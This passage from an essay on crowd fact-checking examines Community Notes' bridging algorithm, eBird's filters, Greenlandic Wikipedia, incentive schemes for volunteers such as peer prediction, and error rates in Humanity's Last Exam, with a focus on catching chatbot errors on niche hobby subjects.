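Displaying a note changes who rates it and how. Ratings per 15 minutes jumped by 39% when a note appeared, with a jump of 90% for notes that later disappeared and 17% for those that lasted. People who usually agreed with the note's writer rated it more favourably after it appeared, and people who usually disagreed rated it less favourably. When Chuai and colleagues removed the ratings of those who usually disagreed and reran the algorithm, scores rose most for the notes that later disappeared. They conclude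 that partisan rating explains the disappearances better than poor quality does.

They may be right, but leaving out the most hostile ratings would raise a bad note's score as well. Some notes would disappear even without hostility, because a note that barely passes on its early ratings can easily fall below the threshold when more arrive.

A few very active people also have a large effect on the verdicts. Nudo and colleagues removed the 10,000 most active raters, less than 1% of the total, and scored all the notes again. Of the notes that the algorithm classed as not helpful in at least one run, only 69% got that verdict in both. Some change was inevitable because the test also removed a substantial share of the ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos found that the most active 1% of raters supply 23% of all ratings.

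### More than one line of disagreement

X's formula gives each person a single position, as if all disagreement lay along one line. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second axis in 2022, when they had few ratings, and it hardly improved the predictions. Andreou and Sirivianos repeated the test on 55.7 million ratings from 2026. They hid 2% of the ratings, fitted the formula to the rest and measured how far its predictions were from the hidden ones, on a scale where "helpful" is 1 and "not helpful" is 0:

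| Number of axes | Typical error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.377 |
| One | 0.309 |
| Two | 0.290 |
| Three | 0.289 |

Adding a second axis clearly helps, but a third adds almost nothing. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second axis as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID and Ukraine lie furthest along it. Two people who vote the same way may still disagree about whether to believe a health agency. The trust interpretation is a guess based on the topics, since nobody asked the raters what they trusted. The evidence that the second axis reflects a lasting difference between people is stronger. Positions learnt from ratings on eight other topics predicted how the same people would rate notes on COVID and Ukraine much more accurately with two axes than with one.

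A note can therefore appeal to both left and right and still divide people. Andreou and Sirivianos found that, among notes with at least 100 ratings and little political division, X had published 71.5% of those closest to neutral on the second axis but only 11.7% of those furthest from it. Adding the axis to the formula would not by itself get the rejected notes published, because they also score low on general helpfulness in the two-axis version, and some may deserve that score. The present rule would become stricter if it required agreement across both divides, and would let more notes through if it accepted agreement across either.

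Political division also depends on the topic. X published 27% of notes about scams and fraud, but under 7% of those about immigration or about Israel and Gaza. People of all political views can recognise a fake giveaway. Lens mounts are not politically divisive either, but very few people would recognise a mistake about them.

### What bridging would do to a hobbyists' dispute

If people's political positions have no bearing on how they rate a note, multiplying the positions adds almost nothing to the prediction, and the algorithm does little more than average the ratings and adjust for leniency. With the numbers from the Notes A and B example, a note would need only about 60% favourable ratings, well below the old 84%. A note that wrongly listed the camera as having a screw mount could easily pass with support from left-wing and right-wing people who had never seen the camera.

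Agreement between political opponents is useful evidence because they have opposite biases, so a claim they both accept is less likely to come from either bias. But people who don't know the camera all have the same reason to guess the screw mount, so their agreement is weak evidence, however much they disagree about politics.

X does not favour raters for knowing a subject either. *Contributor Scores*, a page in the Community Notes guide, explains that the programme gives more weight to people who are good at identifying what others with different points of view will find helpful. Suppose a collector rates ten notes about cameras, agrees with the other raters on six, and correctly rejects four that everyone else approved. The collector matches only 60% of the verdicts, so the algorithm drops them.

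Hobbies have their own divides. Naturalists speak of "splitters", who recognise many narrowly defined species, and "lumpers", who prefer fewer and broader ones. Since the 2023 revision of the plant genus *Geleznowia*, two people who know it equally well might give the same plant different names. Collectors may argue for years about whether a particular workshop made an unsigned piece. An algorithm that learnt only from these people's ratings would find these divides instead of the political one.

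Requiring agreement across opposing sides might work well for a dispute about names. A note that gives only the new name would please the splitters and annoy the lumpers. A note that gives both names and explains that a 2023 revision treats the plant as a separate species could satisfy both sides, and it would tell the reader more.

The camera is a harder case. Suppose eight club members rely on a guide that says "screw mount", two others own the camera, and earlier disagreements have led the algorithm to place the two groups at opposite ends of its axis. The algorithm cannot detect which group is better informed. A note giving the correct answer, a bayonet mount, gets two favourable ratings out of ten, and a note giving the screw mount gets eight. In the formula both score 0.29, like Note A, and neither appears. This is better than a majority vote, which would have chosen the screw mount,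 but the person who inherited the camera still has no answer.

### Replacing the political axis, or dropping it

X has already moved some way from using a single axis for every topic. Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a change to the programme's public documentation, describes separate models for particular topics, each of which uses only the ratings on that topic. A model for cameras could learn what camera collectors disagree about. But X had to leave its usual filter on raters out of these models, because the filter removed too many ratings for the models to make confident predictions. Thirty collectors who each rated 20 claims would produce only 600 ratings, compared with the 124,241 ratings by 3,261 people from which the 2022 algorithm learnt its axis.

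Small language communities on X have a similar shortage. Notes in Greek script have a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X publishes 7.8% of them, compared with 10.9% overall. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the gap in publication rates disappeared. They suggest recruiting more raters, and they warn against lowering the threshold for small groups, because someone could most easily assemble a coordinated group in a small, close-knit community. A collectors' club is open to the same risk because it is also small and close-knit.

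Organisers could also ask raters what their judgement is based on, and use the answers to define the sides. For example, they could require agreement between someone who has handled the camera and someone who has seen the maker's catalogue. This preserves what makes bridging useful, since the two raters would have different reasons to be wrong, and it needs only a handful of ratings. But it depends on raters answering honestly, and on somebody noticing when one source has copied another.

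Other proposals would change the weight of individual raters, and Andreou and Sirivianos describe two from 2026. Goyal, Arora and Goel add a measure of each rater's quality to the formula but keep the single axis. Alimohammadi and colleagues argue that the present system pressures people with minority views to rate like the majority, and would weight raters by demonstrated reliability instead of agreement. Their approach would suit the collector who rejected four bad notes, provided that there were enough settled questions to measure raters' reliability.

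X's Community Notes requires a higher score before showing a note, and may block it altogether, when the note gets more "incorrect" ratings than expected from people who seemed unlikely to give them. This resembles the surprisingly popular rule, except that an algorithm, not people, makes the predictions. The same method could be useful to hobbyists, since an objection from a collector who approves nearly everything would carry more weight than one from a habitual objector.

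There is a good case for dropping the axis when a subject has no stable divide. Suppose ten collectors all approve a correct note about the camera, nobody else rates it, and all ten happen to lean the same way politically. With the numbers used earlier, the note's general helpfulness would be only 0.13, and it would fail because nobody who leans the other way had rated it, even though the collectors were well informed. Dropping the axis would raise the score to about 0.79. The scheme could then focus on identifying which raters know the camera.

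Dropping the requirement everywhere would be a mistake, because some obscure subjects are political. Local historians may disagree bitterly about a massacre or the proper name of a town near a disputed border, and a majority among them may only reflect which side has more members online. An organiser with enough data could run Andreou and Sirivianos's test on each subject, hiding some ratings and keeping the axis that separates the sides only if it helps to predict them. The test has to use hidden ratings because the formula still produced two axes of equal size when the researchers shuffled the ratings at random, although those axes did not improve its predictions. Thirty collectors would not produce enough ratings for this test, but anyone who has spent a year in their club probably knows what they argue about.

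## Which errors no one checks

A scoring rule can only work on submitted reports, and most false claims probably go unreported. The number of reports a false claim gets depends on how many people read it, how many of them know the subject, and how many of those bother to report the error.

Suppose that n people read a claim, a share k of them know the subject well enough to see the mistake, and a share r of those report it. Each reader then has a chance of kr of sending a report and a chance of 1 − kr of sending none. If the readers act independently, the chance that nobody sends one is (1 − kr)<sup>n</sup>, so the chance of at least one report is

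1 − (1 − kr)<sup>n</sup>

If 0.2% of readers would recognise the mistake about the camera's lens mount and 5% of those would report it, each reader has a 0.01% chance of reporting it. Ten thousand readers then have a 63% chance of producing at least one report, and it takes about 30,000 to reach 95%. But ten readers have a 94% chance if an organiser chooses them so that half know the camera and half of those report what they notice.

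When reports are rare, doubling any of the three numbers roughly doubles the chance of getting a report. An organiser who cannot find more readers can look for better-informed ones or make reporting easier.

One report may not be enough for a verdict. With 10,000 readers, the chance of at least two reports is 26%, and the chance of at least five is 0.4%. But once one collector has reported an error, the organiser can ask four others about it directly instead of waiting for them to come across it.

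In practice, different claims also reach different readers. People who open a web page about an obscure camera are often collectors, so k may be far above 0.2%. A newspaper column about clearing a relative's house may have no collectors among its readers. If k is zero, adding readers does not help.

### Why chatbot answers are the hard case

A chatbot's answer normally has one reader, which gives the 0.01% chance above. The true chance is lower, because people mostly ask about things they don't know. The main exceptions are enthusiasts who test a chatbot on their own subject, but they may not think of the questions a beginner would ask.

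A model that guesses "screw mount" for one owner will probably give the next owner the same wrong answer, so the error can reach many people. If a few thousand copies of a camera exist, perhaps 50 people will ask about it in a year. On the same assumptions, the chance that at least one of them reports the error is about 0.5%.

Popular questions have a different problem. When a reader gets a wrong web page corrected, everyone who visits later sees the correction. But if 10,000 people ask a chatbot the same question, each gets a newly worded answer in a separate conversation. A report about one answer helps the other users only if the developer recognises that all the answers make the same claim.

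Some users find out later that an answer was wrong. A camera owner who was told that a lens would fit learns otherwise when it arrives, and then knows more about the mount than most people. Few will go back to a conversation from two weeks earlier to report the error. Other users, such as someone who asks when a village chapel was built, may never have a reason to doubt the answer.

### Letting other people see the answers

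A developer could publish the chatbot's answers in a searchable public log. Grok's replies on X already work somewhat like this. A user who doubts a post can reply to it with "@grok is this true?", and Grok's answer appears publicly below the question. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a count of more than 1.5 million such requests in English to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

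Publishing an answer does not guarantee readers. Wack and Warren cite Bobek and colleagues, who found that Grok's replies often reached only small audiences. A log would be more useful to collectors if they could sort it by subject, as iNaturalist's volunteers sort photographs by species.

The larger objection to publishing chats is privacy. People who question Grok under a post chose to do so in public. In a private chat, someone asking about a camera may mention that their father has just died, or list what else was in the house and what it might be worth. A developer could hardly publish such conversations by default. If it published only those that users agreed to share, the log would probably contain few questions about health or money. Publishing chats would also put more wrong answers on the web, where other chatbots could find them.

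The developer could expose fewer people by drawing answers at random, removing the names and showing the answers to specialists. iNaturalist's accuracy experiments do much the same with its records. Sampling is a good way to estimate how often a chatbot is wrong, but a poor way to find any particular error. If a developer samples 10,000 answers out of 100 million, each answer has a 0.01% chance of being selected, no better than the chance that one random reader would report it. Sampling only answers to questions about cameras would improve the odds of finding an error on that subject.

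Removing names may not be enough to hide who asked a question in a small hobby. If the question gives a prototype's serial number, every serious collector could know who owns it. It would be safer to show the specialists only the single claim to be checked, such as "this model takes the 39 mm screw mount". They would then miss some context, such as the owner's remark that the camera is an early version.

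Routing sends a question to people who are likely to know the answer, as in the example of ten chosen readers. Wack and colleagues recommend something similar for Community Notes. Software would estimate how plausible each claim is. If volunteers had not rated the notes on a plausible claim within a set time, the software would pass it to professional fact-checkers. The platform could also alert raters who have shown expertise in the subject. Wack and colleagues concede that paying professionals would make the system more expensive to expand than one run only by volunteers. For cameras, the specialists would have to be collectors.

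Routing works only if the system can identify which answers a hobbyist should check. A model's confidence is an unreliable guide, because it may be wrongly confident that the camera has the common mount. The subject may be a better guide, so a developer could route questions about any maker that few web pages mention, however confident the model seems.

Fewer strangers see a question routed to hobbyists than one in a public log, but they belong to a small circle and may know the person who asked. The chatbot could ask for permission first. The camera's owner has a good reason to agree, since waiting a day is better than buying the wrong lens. Asking permission and then sending only the claim seems the best compromise for questions like this one. It would work less well for a medical question, because the user may need an answer at once and have more to keep private.

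### Public posts that never get a verdict

A false claim may go unchecked even when it is public. Wack and colleagues cite an analysis of four years of Community Notes by Mohammadi and colleagues, which found that only 13.55% of posts with at least one proposed note ever displayed one. Some of the proposed notes did not deserve to be displayed. The figure also leaves out posts for which nobody wrote a note, so the share of all misleading posts that displayed a note must be lower, unless many of the posts with proposed notes were not misleading.

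Most Community Notes on X get no verdict, even though 605,000 people now write or rate a note in a given month. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), since updated with data to June 2026, reports that 9.4% of notes had the status "helpful" and 87.1% still needed more ratings. The system had judged the other 3.5% or so not helpful. The share of notes that reach "helpful" has mostly fallen since May 2024.

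Notes that do appear take 26 hours on average, according to Mohammadi and colleagues, partly because the bridging algorithm requires ratings from people who usually disagree. By then most people who will see the post have seen it. Slaughter and colleagues found in 2025 that notes attached more than 47 hours after a post hardly reduced its spread. Delay would matter much less for a correction about the camera's mount, since someone else may ask about it next year.

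Wack and Warren instead measured coverage among posts that users had doubted. They took a 10% random sample of replies from January and February 2026 that asked Grok whether a post was true. After they dropped deleted posts and replies within conversations, 29,294 posts remained. Contributors had written a note on 15.6% of these, and 3.3% displayed one.

Many of the doubted posts needed no correction. Grok judged 51.4% of the posts true where it gave a definite verdict. Of those it judged false, 7.0% displayed a note, and the rest carried no visible correction. Grok makes mistakes too. Wack and Warren had Perplexity's model judge a sample of the same posts, and among the claims it could resolve, it agreed with about 80% of Grok's "false" verdicts. Errors on that scale could not explain why so few posts displayed a note.

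Coverage also varied by topic. The last column below divides the posts that displayed a note by those for which someone had written one:

| Topic | Someone wrote a note | A note appeared | Share of posts with a note that displayed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 11.3% | 1.9% | 17% |
| Politics and government | 20.2% | 2.7% | 13% |
| Economy and business | 11.1% | 2.8% | 25% |
| Health and medicine | 21.7% | 4.7% | 22% |
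| Technology and AI | 15.2% | 5.1% | 34% |
| All posts | 15.6% | 3.3% | 21% |

Political posts received many notes, but few of those notes gained enough agreement to appear. Sports posts received few notes, and few of those appeared. Technology posts received an average number of notes, and a note appeared on a third of the posts that had received one. Grok rated 55% of both sports and technology posts as true, so the gap between them is not due to sports posts being more accurate.

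The differences between topics are rough estimates, because about 21 sports posts and 55 technology posts displayed a note, and Wack and Warren's keyword program could not assign 41% of all the posts to a topic. The topics are also far broader than any hobby. "Technology" covers both a rumour about a new phone, which millions of people can check, and a claim about a 1950s lens mount.

Notes tended to go to widely seen posts, as the formula would predict. Posts with at least one note made up 15.6% of the total but had 33.6% of the likes. An error about a minor subject has fewer readers, and outside a specialist forum, few of them know enough to notice it.

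X publicly displays a note only if it calls a post misleading. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes defending 1,557 of the doubted posts, and X displayed none of those notes. A hobbyists' scheme could easily avoid this problem by letting collectors record that they checked a claim and found it correct. Without such records, nobody can tell these claims from ones that no one has checked. If half of the claims that people doubt are true, the records would also save the next collector from repeating the check.

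### Claims that look hard to check

Readers who could check a claim may still leave it to someone else, as Wack and colleagues found with vaccine posts. The odds that a note was displayed fell by about 19% (plausible range 9% to 29%) with each additional point on their five-point difficulty scale.

Survey participants rated the claims that looked hardest as more believable than those that looked easiest, with averages of 2.80 and 1.70 out of five. Wack and colleagues averaged the ratings for each post and found that 10.5% of the easy posts had displayed a note, compared with 4.6% of the posts that were both hard and believable, which made up 22% of the sample.

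Wack and colleagues estimate that the difficulty of checking a claim accounts for about 48% of the link between its believability and its lack of a note. That link was weak and fell just short of statistical significance. The same participants also rated believability and difficulty at the same time, so some may have called a claim hard to check because they half believed it. The evidence that hard-to-check claims are less likely to get notes is much stronger than the evidence that difficulty explains why believable claims go without them.

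Wack and colleagues controlled for likes, reposts and follower counts, so the popularity of the posts doesn't explain the result. The quality of the notes may explain some of it, because raters called notes on hard posts incomplete more often, though not incorrect or biased. Among posts that did display a note, the hard ones had not waited noticeably longer. A note on a hard claim seems either to get enough raters at about the usual speed or never to get them.

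Wack and colleagues expect the effect to be larger for subjects that people care about less than vaccines. Hobbies might show the opposite, since iNaturalist's specialists seek out difficult photographs. The study's difficulty ratings also came from members of the public, not the volunteers who rate notes. Almost all of them would think a claim about the camera's mount was hard to check, but a collector could quickly check it against their own collection. Routing such claims to people who can easily check them would help, and it may help more than Wack and colleagues' other suggestion, which is to give extra credit for hard cases.

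### Errors that fit expectations

In *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*, Streby and three anonymous colleagues tested eBird's automatic filters with made-up sightings. In 2017 they ran accounts for 196 fictitious birdwatchers, four in every US state except Hawaii. They made most of their lists by copying about three-quarters of the species from a real birdwatcher's recent list.

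The researchers also meant each account to report one bird just outside eBird's expected dates or area for the species. One account reported a fox sparrow in an Ohio county on 9 May, when eBird's filter listed the species as expected only until the first week of the month. eBird requires a comment on such records, and the researchers entered one of four short phrases, such as "Saw Well".

eBird accepted all 19,295 of the expected records, although nobody had seen any of the birds. Of the 93 unexpected records in the final analysis, it accepted 27 (29%) without asking the observer anything. The other 66 had still not entered the public database more than two and a half years later.

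The result for expected records matters more for AI errors. The filter is designed to check only whether a sighting is plausible, and about 94% of the records that eBird receives pass. A false claim that the camera has a screw mount would also pass such a filter. Even contrary evidence may go unnoticed. Streby and colleagues cite a 2022 study of two hard-to-identify flycatchers in which, in some circumstances, up to 71.4% of the photographs contradicted the name on the record.

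The false sightings probably did little harm to eBird's maps, however. The researchers had copied species that real birdwatchers had just reported from the same places, so most of those birds were probably there that week. The camera example is different because the plausible claim is itself wrong.

The result for unexpected records is harder to interpret. Streby and colleagues treat the invented sightings as stand-ins for true ones, and conclude that eBird accepts at most 29% of unexpected true sightings. But a reviewer who kept the invented sparrow out of the database made the right decision, since there was no bird and the only evidence for it was a two-word comment. A birdwatcher who had really seen one might have offered a photograph or a proper description.

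The 93 records are also an unusual selection from the 195 the researchers submitted. Their university's ethics board barred them from using data gathered after they had sent any email during the review process. They sent emails only to answer reviewers' questions, so the 102 excluded records are apparently the ones reviewers had asked about. If so, reviewers followed up on about half of the unexpected sightings, and the 29% figure applies only to the rest.

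Streby and colleagues also report that 34% of their unexpected records received no apparent scrutiny. That is 66 of the 195 records, the same number that never appeared, so those 66 were probably waiting for a reviewer and had not been rejected. If so, the audit is better evidence of a shortage of reviewers than of the "near-total confirmation bias" that its abstract describes.

The study is an August 2026 preprint, and Streby is its only named author. It also describes a bitter dispute with Cornell University over the research. Alexander Lin-Moore objected on the preprint's comment page that eBird had kept out most of the fake records its filters flagged, as it promises to do, and that 11 pages of discussion were based on four numbers. Streby replied that people with close ties to eBird had misinterpreted the study's intent and conclusions. eBird is not known to have replied publicly.

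A scheme for collectors would face both of eBird's problems. A report that says "it takes a bayonet, I've seen one" is unexpected and has no more support than "Saw Well", so whoever receives it should ask for a photograph before deciding. The scheme should also send specialists a random selection of claims that look ordinary, because plausible mistakes would otherwise never be checked.

### Where too few readers know the language

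Random checks and routing both need someone who can judge the claim. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, far more than the few dozen collectors who know the camera. Yet in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, a member of the committee that decides on such closures writes that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed to the site in two decades. Most of the articles were short or unintelligible, and machine translation had often produced nonsense.

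People who did not speak Greenlandic added much of the text on the Greenlandic Wikipedia, according to Eurac Research's *Greenland*. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the site, found that many pages looked plausible only to people who didn't know the language. Other small editions have had similar problems. In 2025, volunteers on four African-language Wikipedias estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations.

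Plenty of Greenlandic speakers could have spotted the errors, but hardly any of them edited the site. Suppose a page gets 100 visits a year, one visitor in ten reads Greenlandic, and 1% of those readers correct what they find. The page then has about a 10% chance of being corrected in a year. The errors may also drive away the speakers who could fix them. With only one or two contributors, nobody can give an independent second opinion.

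The damage can spread because Wikipedia may be one of the largest bodies of text online in such a language. A model trained on it will learn from the bad translations, and people may then use that model to write more articles.

The committee accepted the proposal to close the Greenlandic edition. Closing it stops people from adding more nonsense without requiring a volunteer to correct every page, but it also shuts out any speaker who might have wanted to write a good article. A chatbot developer faces a similar choice if it cannot find anyone to check the answers in a language. It can have the chatbot decline to answer more often in that language, which will reduce the number of both false and true answers users get.

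## What makes people report errors carefully

A developer that would rather have its AI answer questions on niche subjects than decline them needs people to check the answers. On iNaturalist, eBird, Wikipedia and Community Notes, nearly everyone who checks facts is unpaid. Some enjoy the subject, some want a good reputation among people who know it, and some dislike seeing mistakes in a reference they use. A thumbs-down button offers them very little, because it brings no reply and no recognition from other hobbyists.

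### What keeps volunteers going

Even a token of recognition can keep people working. *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (Gallus, 2017) describes an experiment on the German-language Wikipedia. Gallus and senior editors created an award for newcomers called the "Edelweiss with Star". Winners got a picture on their talk page and their pseudonym on a public list, so the award was worth no money and could not help anyone's career. Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, Gallus screened out vandals and advertisers, then gave the award to 150 of the remaining newcomers, chosen at random.

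Of the 1,617 winners in the final data, 42% edited again in the following month, compared with 35% of the 2,390 newcomers who got nothing. Counting only edits to articles, the figures were 36% and 32%. Winners were still more likely to be active in each of the next four quarters. They were also more willing to do dull coordination work behind the scenes, perhaps because they had begun to see themselves as members of the community.

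The experiment measured whether people stayed, not whether their edits were accurate, and an award for the number of reports could easily make people less careful. It also depended on the losers not knowing they had lost. Gallus did not randomly assign the higher levels of the award, because people who had worked for one and missed it might have been discouraged. Losers could be discouraged in the same way in a club of thirty collectors, where everyone would know who had won.

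Community Notes uses a different reward, the right to write notes. New contributors can only rate notes by other people. They gain points when a rating matches the verdict the note later receives, lose points when it doesn't, and can write notes once their score reaches five. This gives them a reason to rate carefully, but a collector who correctly rejects notes that everyone else approves will take longer to earn the right to write.

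People who rate notes on X get less recognition than people who write them. Outsiders publish leader boards of people whose notes often appear, but Wack and colleagues point out that nobody does this for raters, and that it is hard to tell whether a particular rating was good. They add that an experienced rater can skip a note because many others could rate it equally well. In a hobby with thirty experts, a rater has less reason to skip one because few others could rate it.

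Many contributors to Community Notes leave. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 40% of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023 were still writing a year later. For those who started in the second half of 2024, the figure was 31%. People may give up because nobody sees their work, since X displays only about a tenth of notes.

The researchers tested this by comparing first-time writers whose notes scored just above the threshold for display with those whose notes scored just below it. The two groups should be much alike, so any difference in what they did next would probably come from having a note displayed. Display raised the chance of writing a second note by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, from about 69%. But the plausible range ran from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 24, so the data do not establish that people stop writing notes because their first one wasn't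 displayed.

Other evidence suggests that visibility matters somewhat but is not essential. When X briefly stopped showing any notes in May 2025, the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. On Grokipedia, people kept suggesting edits during the months when their suggestions were not acted on. Some people will apparently correct errors for a long time without a response, but it would be unwise for a scheme to depend on this.

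### When a report is worth making

A scheme that wants careful reports can reward good ones and penalise bad ones. Suppose it pays *b* when it confirms a report and charges *d* when it rejects one. The charge could be money or lost points. Someone whose report has a chance *p* of being confirmed should send it only if

pb − (1 − p)d > 0, which means p > d/(b + d)

If a correct report earns $5 and a wrong one loses $20, a hobbyist can expect to gain from reporting an error only when more than 80% sure of being right. At 80%, the expected reward and the expected penalty are both $4. Kalai and colleagues use the same arithmetic when they propose penalties that make a model abstain unless it is confident.

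A high threshold keeps out guesses, but also some reports worth having. If a chatbot and a collector are each right 90% of the time on such questions, a disagreement between them, with no other evidence, leaves even odds that the chatbot is wrong. The collector should then stay silent, although the organiser would want to hear about a 50% chance of an error and could ask someone else. The scheme could let people mark a report "I think so", to earn or lose $1, or "certain", to earn $5 or lose $20. People would do best to choose "I think so" when their confidence was between 50% and about 83%, and "certain" when it was higher.

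The formula uses the chance that the scheme will confirm a report, which may be lower than the chance that the report is true. A collector may be certain about the bayonet but have no evidence except a memory of handling the camera. If the judges accept 70% of such reports, a penalty of four times the reward will discourage the collector from reporting a real error. Penalties also fail to deter anyone who can open a new account, unless the scheme takes a deposit, and few hobbyists will put down $20 to report an error.

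Effort raises the threshold further. If preparing a report costs *c* in time and trouble whatever the verdict, then reporting pays only when

p > (c + d)/(b + d)

Photographing a camera that is already on the shelf might cost the equivalent of $1, which raises the confidence needed to make reporting worthwhile from 80% to 84%. A cost of $4 raises it to 96%. If the proof is in a catalogue at a distant library and the trip costs more than $5, reporting is never worthwhile, even for someone who is completely certain. This may explain why volunteers leave hard-to-check claims alone.

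Someone who suspects an error but has to investigate to be sure faces a different calculation. If 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and an investigation always finds the truth, checking an answer at random earns 25 cents on average, since one check in twenty leads to a $5 reward. The penalty doesn't affect this person, who reports only confirmed errors, so reducing it would not get more hard claims checked. To do that, the scheme would have to pay more for those claims, or pay for the check whatever it finds.

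### Paying for honest answers without an answer key

These rewards require somebody to know which reports are right, and for an obscure camera there may be no answer key. Paying members when their answers match would be a mistake, because it can reward them for repeating a common error. A collector who knows about the bayonet mount, but expects 70% of the others to say "screw mount", would more than double the chance of a payment by saying "screw mount" too.

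*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) sets out a method called *peer prediction*, which removes this reason to lie. The organiser uses each person's answer to forecast someone else's, and pays according to the forecast's accuracy. Suppose 20% of members usually say "bayonet" about cameras of this kind. When one member says "bayonet", the chance that another will say it is 40%, and when one says "screw mount", the chance is 15%. The organiser pays each member a dollar minus the square of the error in the forecast based on their answer.

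A collector who believes the mount is a bayonet should expect a 40% chance that the next member will say the same. That collector earns 76 cents on average by answering "bayonet" and 70 by answering "screw mount". Someone who believes it is a screw mount earns 87 cents on average by saying so and 81 by answering "bayonet". Honest answers earn more in both cases because the organiser's forecast is most accurate when it is based on what the person really thinks.

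The organiser has to know those percentages beforehand, which is unlikely for a subject that few people have been asked about. Members can also earn more by all saying "screw mount" every time. Each forecast would then be nearly right, and each member would earn about 98 cents without looking at a camera. Thirty people who know one another could drift into this habit without planning it.

*A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (Prelec, 2004) proposes a scoring method that asks people for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. Prelec and colleagues later developed the surprisingly popular rule from the same idea. Under the 2004 method, people earn the natural logarithm of their answer's actual share of the vote divided by its predicted share. If members predict that 15% will say "bayonet" and 30% do, each person who gave that answer earns ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.69. Those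 who said "screw mount", with 70% of the vote and a prediction of 85%, earn −0.19. Accurate predictions also raise a person's score. Prelec proved that honesty earns the highest expected score if everyone else is honest, but the proof assumes a large group whose members reason alike about what other people know.

With three respondents, one person's answer moves the vote by 33 percentage points, so the payment depends mostly on luck. Witkowski and Parkes designed a version in 2012 that works in theory with as few as three people on yes-or-no questions. It assumes that the three agree on how likely each kind of evidence is, which nobody can verify from three replies. All these methods reward honesty rather than accuracy, so four collectors who have read the same mistaken guide can honestly report what it says and be paid. With so few people, asking for a photograph is cheaper and more reliable.

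### Paying reviewers to find mistakes in research

The ERROR programme, led by the psychologist Malte Elson at the University of Bern, pays specialists to look for mistakes in influential research papers, mainly in psychology. It began in February 2024 with 250,000 Swiss francs for four years and a plan for 100 reviews. According to Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, a reviewer gets up to 1,000 francs for checking a paper, plus a bonus that is larger for more serious errors, up to 2,500 francs. The papers' authors get 250 francs for supplying data and answering questions, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

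This design avoids some of the problems with the formula above. The basic fee pays the reviewer for the effort of a difficult check, the bonus gives the reviewer a reason to look hard, and the authors have less to fear from cooperating.

The programme has still been slow. By August 2024 the organisers had chosen 134 papers and had obtained the authors' consent to review only 17. Elson reported in *The ERROR project*, a July 2025 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, that the team had published four complete reviews, one of which found a major error affecting a central conclusion. Four reviews are too few to estimate how often papers are wrong, and authors who doubt their own work are presumably less likely to agree to one.

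The first review, of a 2018 paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel, found only minor errors. The journal's editor decided they did not warrant a correction, according to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*. Wessel then ran a simulation and estimated a 96% chance that his data set still contained at least one undetected error.

Reviewers were hard to find even though the work was paid. They needed the right technical skills and no conflict of interest with the authors, and many who qualified were doctoral students or junior researchers, who might harm their careers by criticising someone senior. Small hobbies have a milder version of this problem. A collector who knows that the standard guide is wrong may also know its author and may want to buy a camera from him.

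ERROR's budget comes to 2,500 francs for each planned review. That is reasonable for a paper that other scientists keep citing, but no developer would spend that much to check claims about one lens mount. Paying people for checking, as well as for the errors they find, would work with much smaller sums.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known attempt to buy scattered expert knowledge for AI is Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions at the limits of what models can answer. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, which built the test, offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, from a prize pool of $500,000 (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). Anyone whose question they accepted could also be a co-author of the paper.

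The offer attracted people with unusual knowledge. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, and their questions included translating Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone and counting the tendons that a particular hummingbird bone supports (University of Sydney, 2026).

Accuracy was a bigger problem. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, audited the chemistry and biology questions that had no images. It found that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 points, according to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In September 2025, Scale AI reported an 18% error rate from its own check, according to an update to the post. Physics had similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 questions closely and found 16 whose official answers were incorrect or physically impossible.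 On another question, about how long a material survives repeated stress, a model was marked wrong for assuming a limit of a million cycles instead of ten million, although both are standard choices.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed the whole exam. They approved 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Many of the repaired questions had the right answer but a fault in the wording or explanation, so these figures do not mean that most of the answers were wrong. The team made repairs only in mathematics, the sciences, medicine and computing, where other people could check the result. Questions from fields with weaker or more subjective standards, which would include many hobbies, tended to remain unsettled.

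FutureHouse blamed the incentive the organisers created by accepting only questions that leading models got wrong. A question with a wrong official answer passes that test easily, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong official answers, and the models can solve 90% of the other 950. The filter then accepts 95 sound questions and up to 50 faulty ones, so the faulty share can rise from 5% to about a third.

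Human reviewers were supposed to catch such cases, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* notes that they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

A bounty for chatbot errors would have the same weakness. It would pay people to disagree with a model that is usually right, so it would collect the contributors' mistakes as well as the model's. As models improve, the contributors' mistakes will make up a growing share of the total.

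### How payment goes wrong

The most common problem with bounties is that they attract many worthless reports. Software companies have long paid outsiders to find security flaws, but the booking-software company MakePlans explains in *Bug bounty* that it stopped because it was receiving many reports from automated scanners and AI tools. These often described faults that did not apply to its systems, and many of the senders ignored follow-up questions. Anyone can now ask one chatbot to find errors in another's answers and submit hundreds of the results. Paying more for more important errors, as ERROR does, discourages people from reporting trivial ones, such as misspelt street names, but somebody still has to read the reports.

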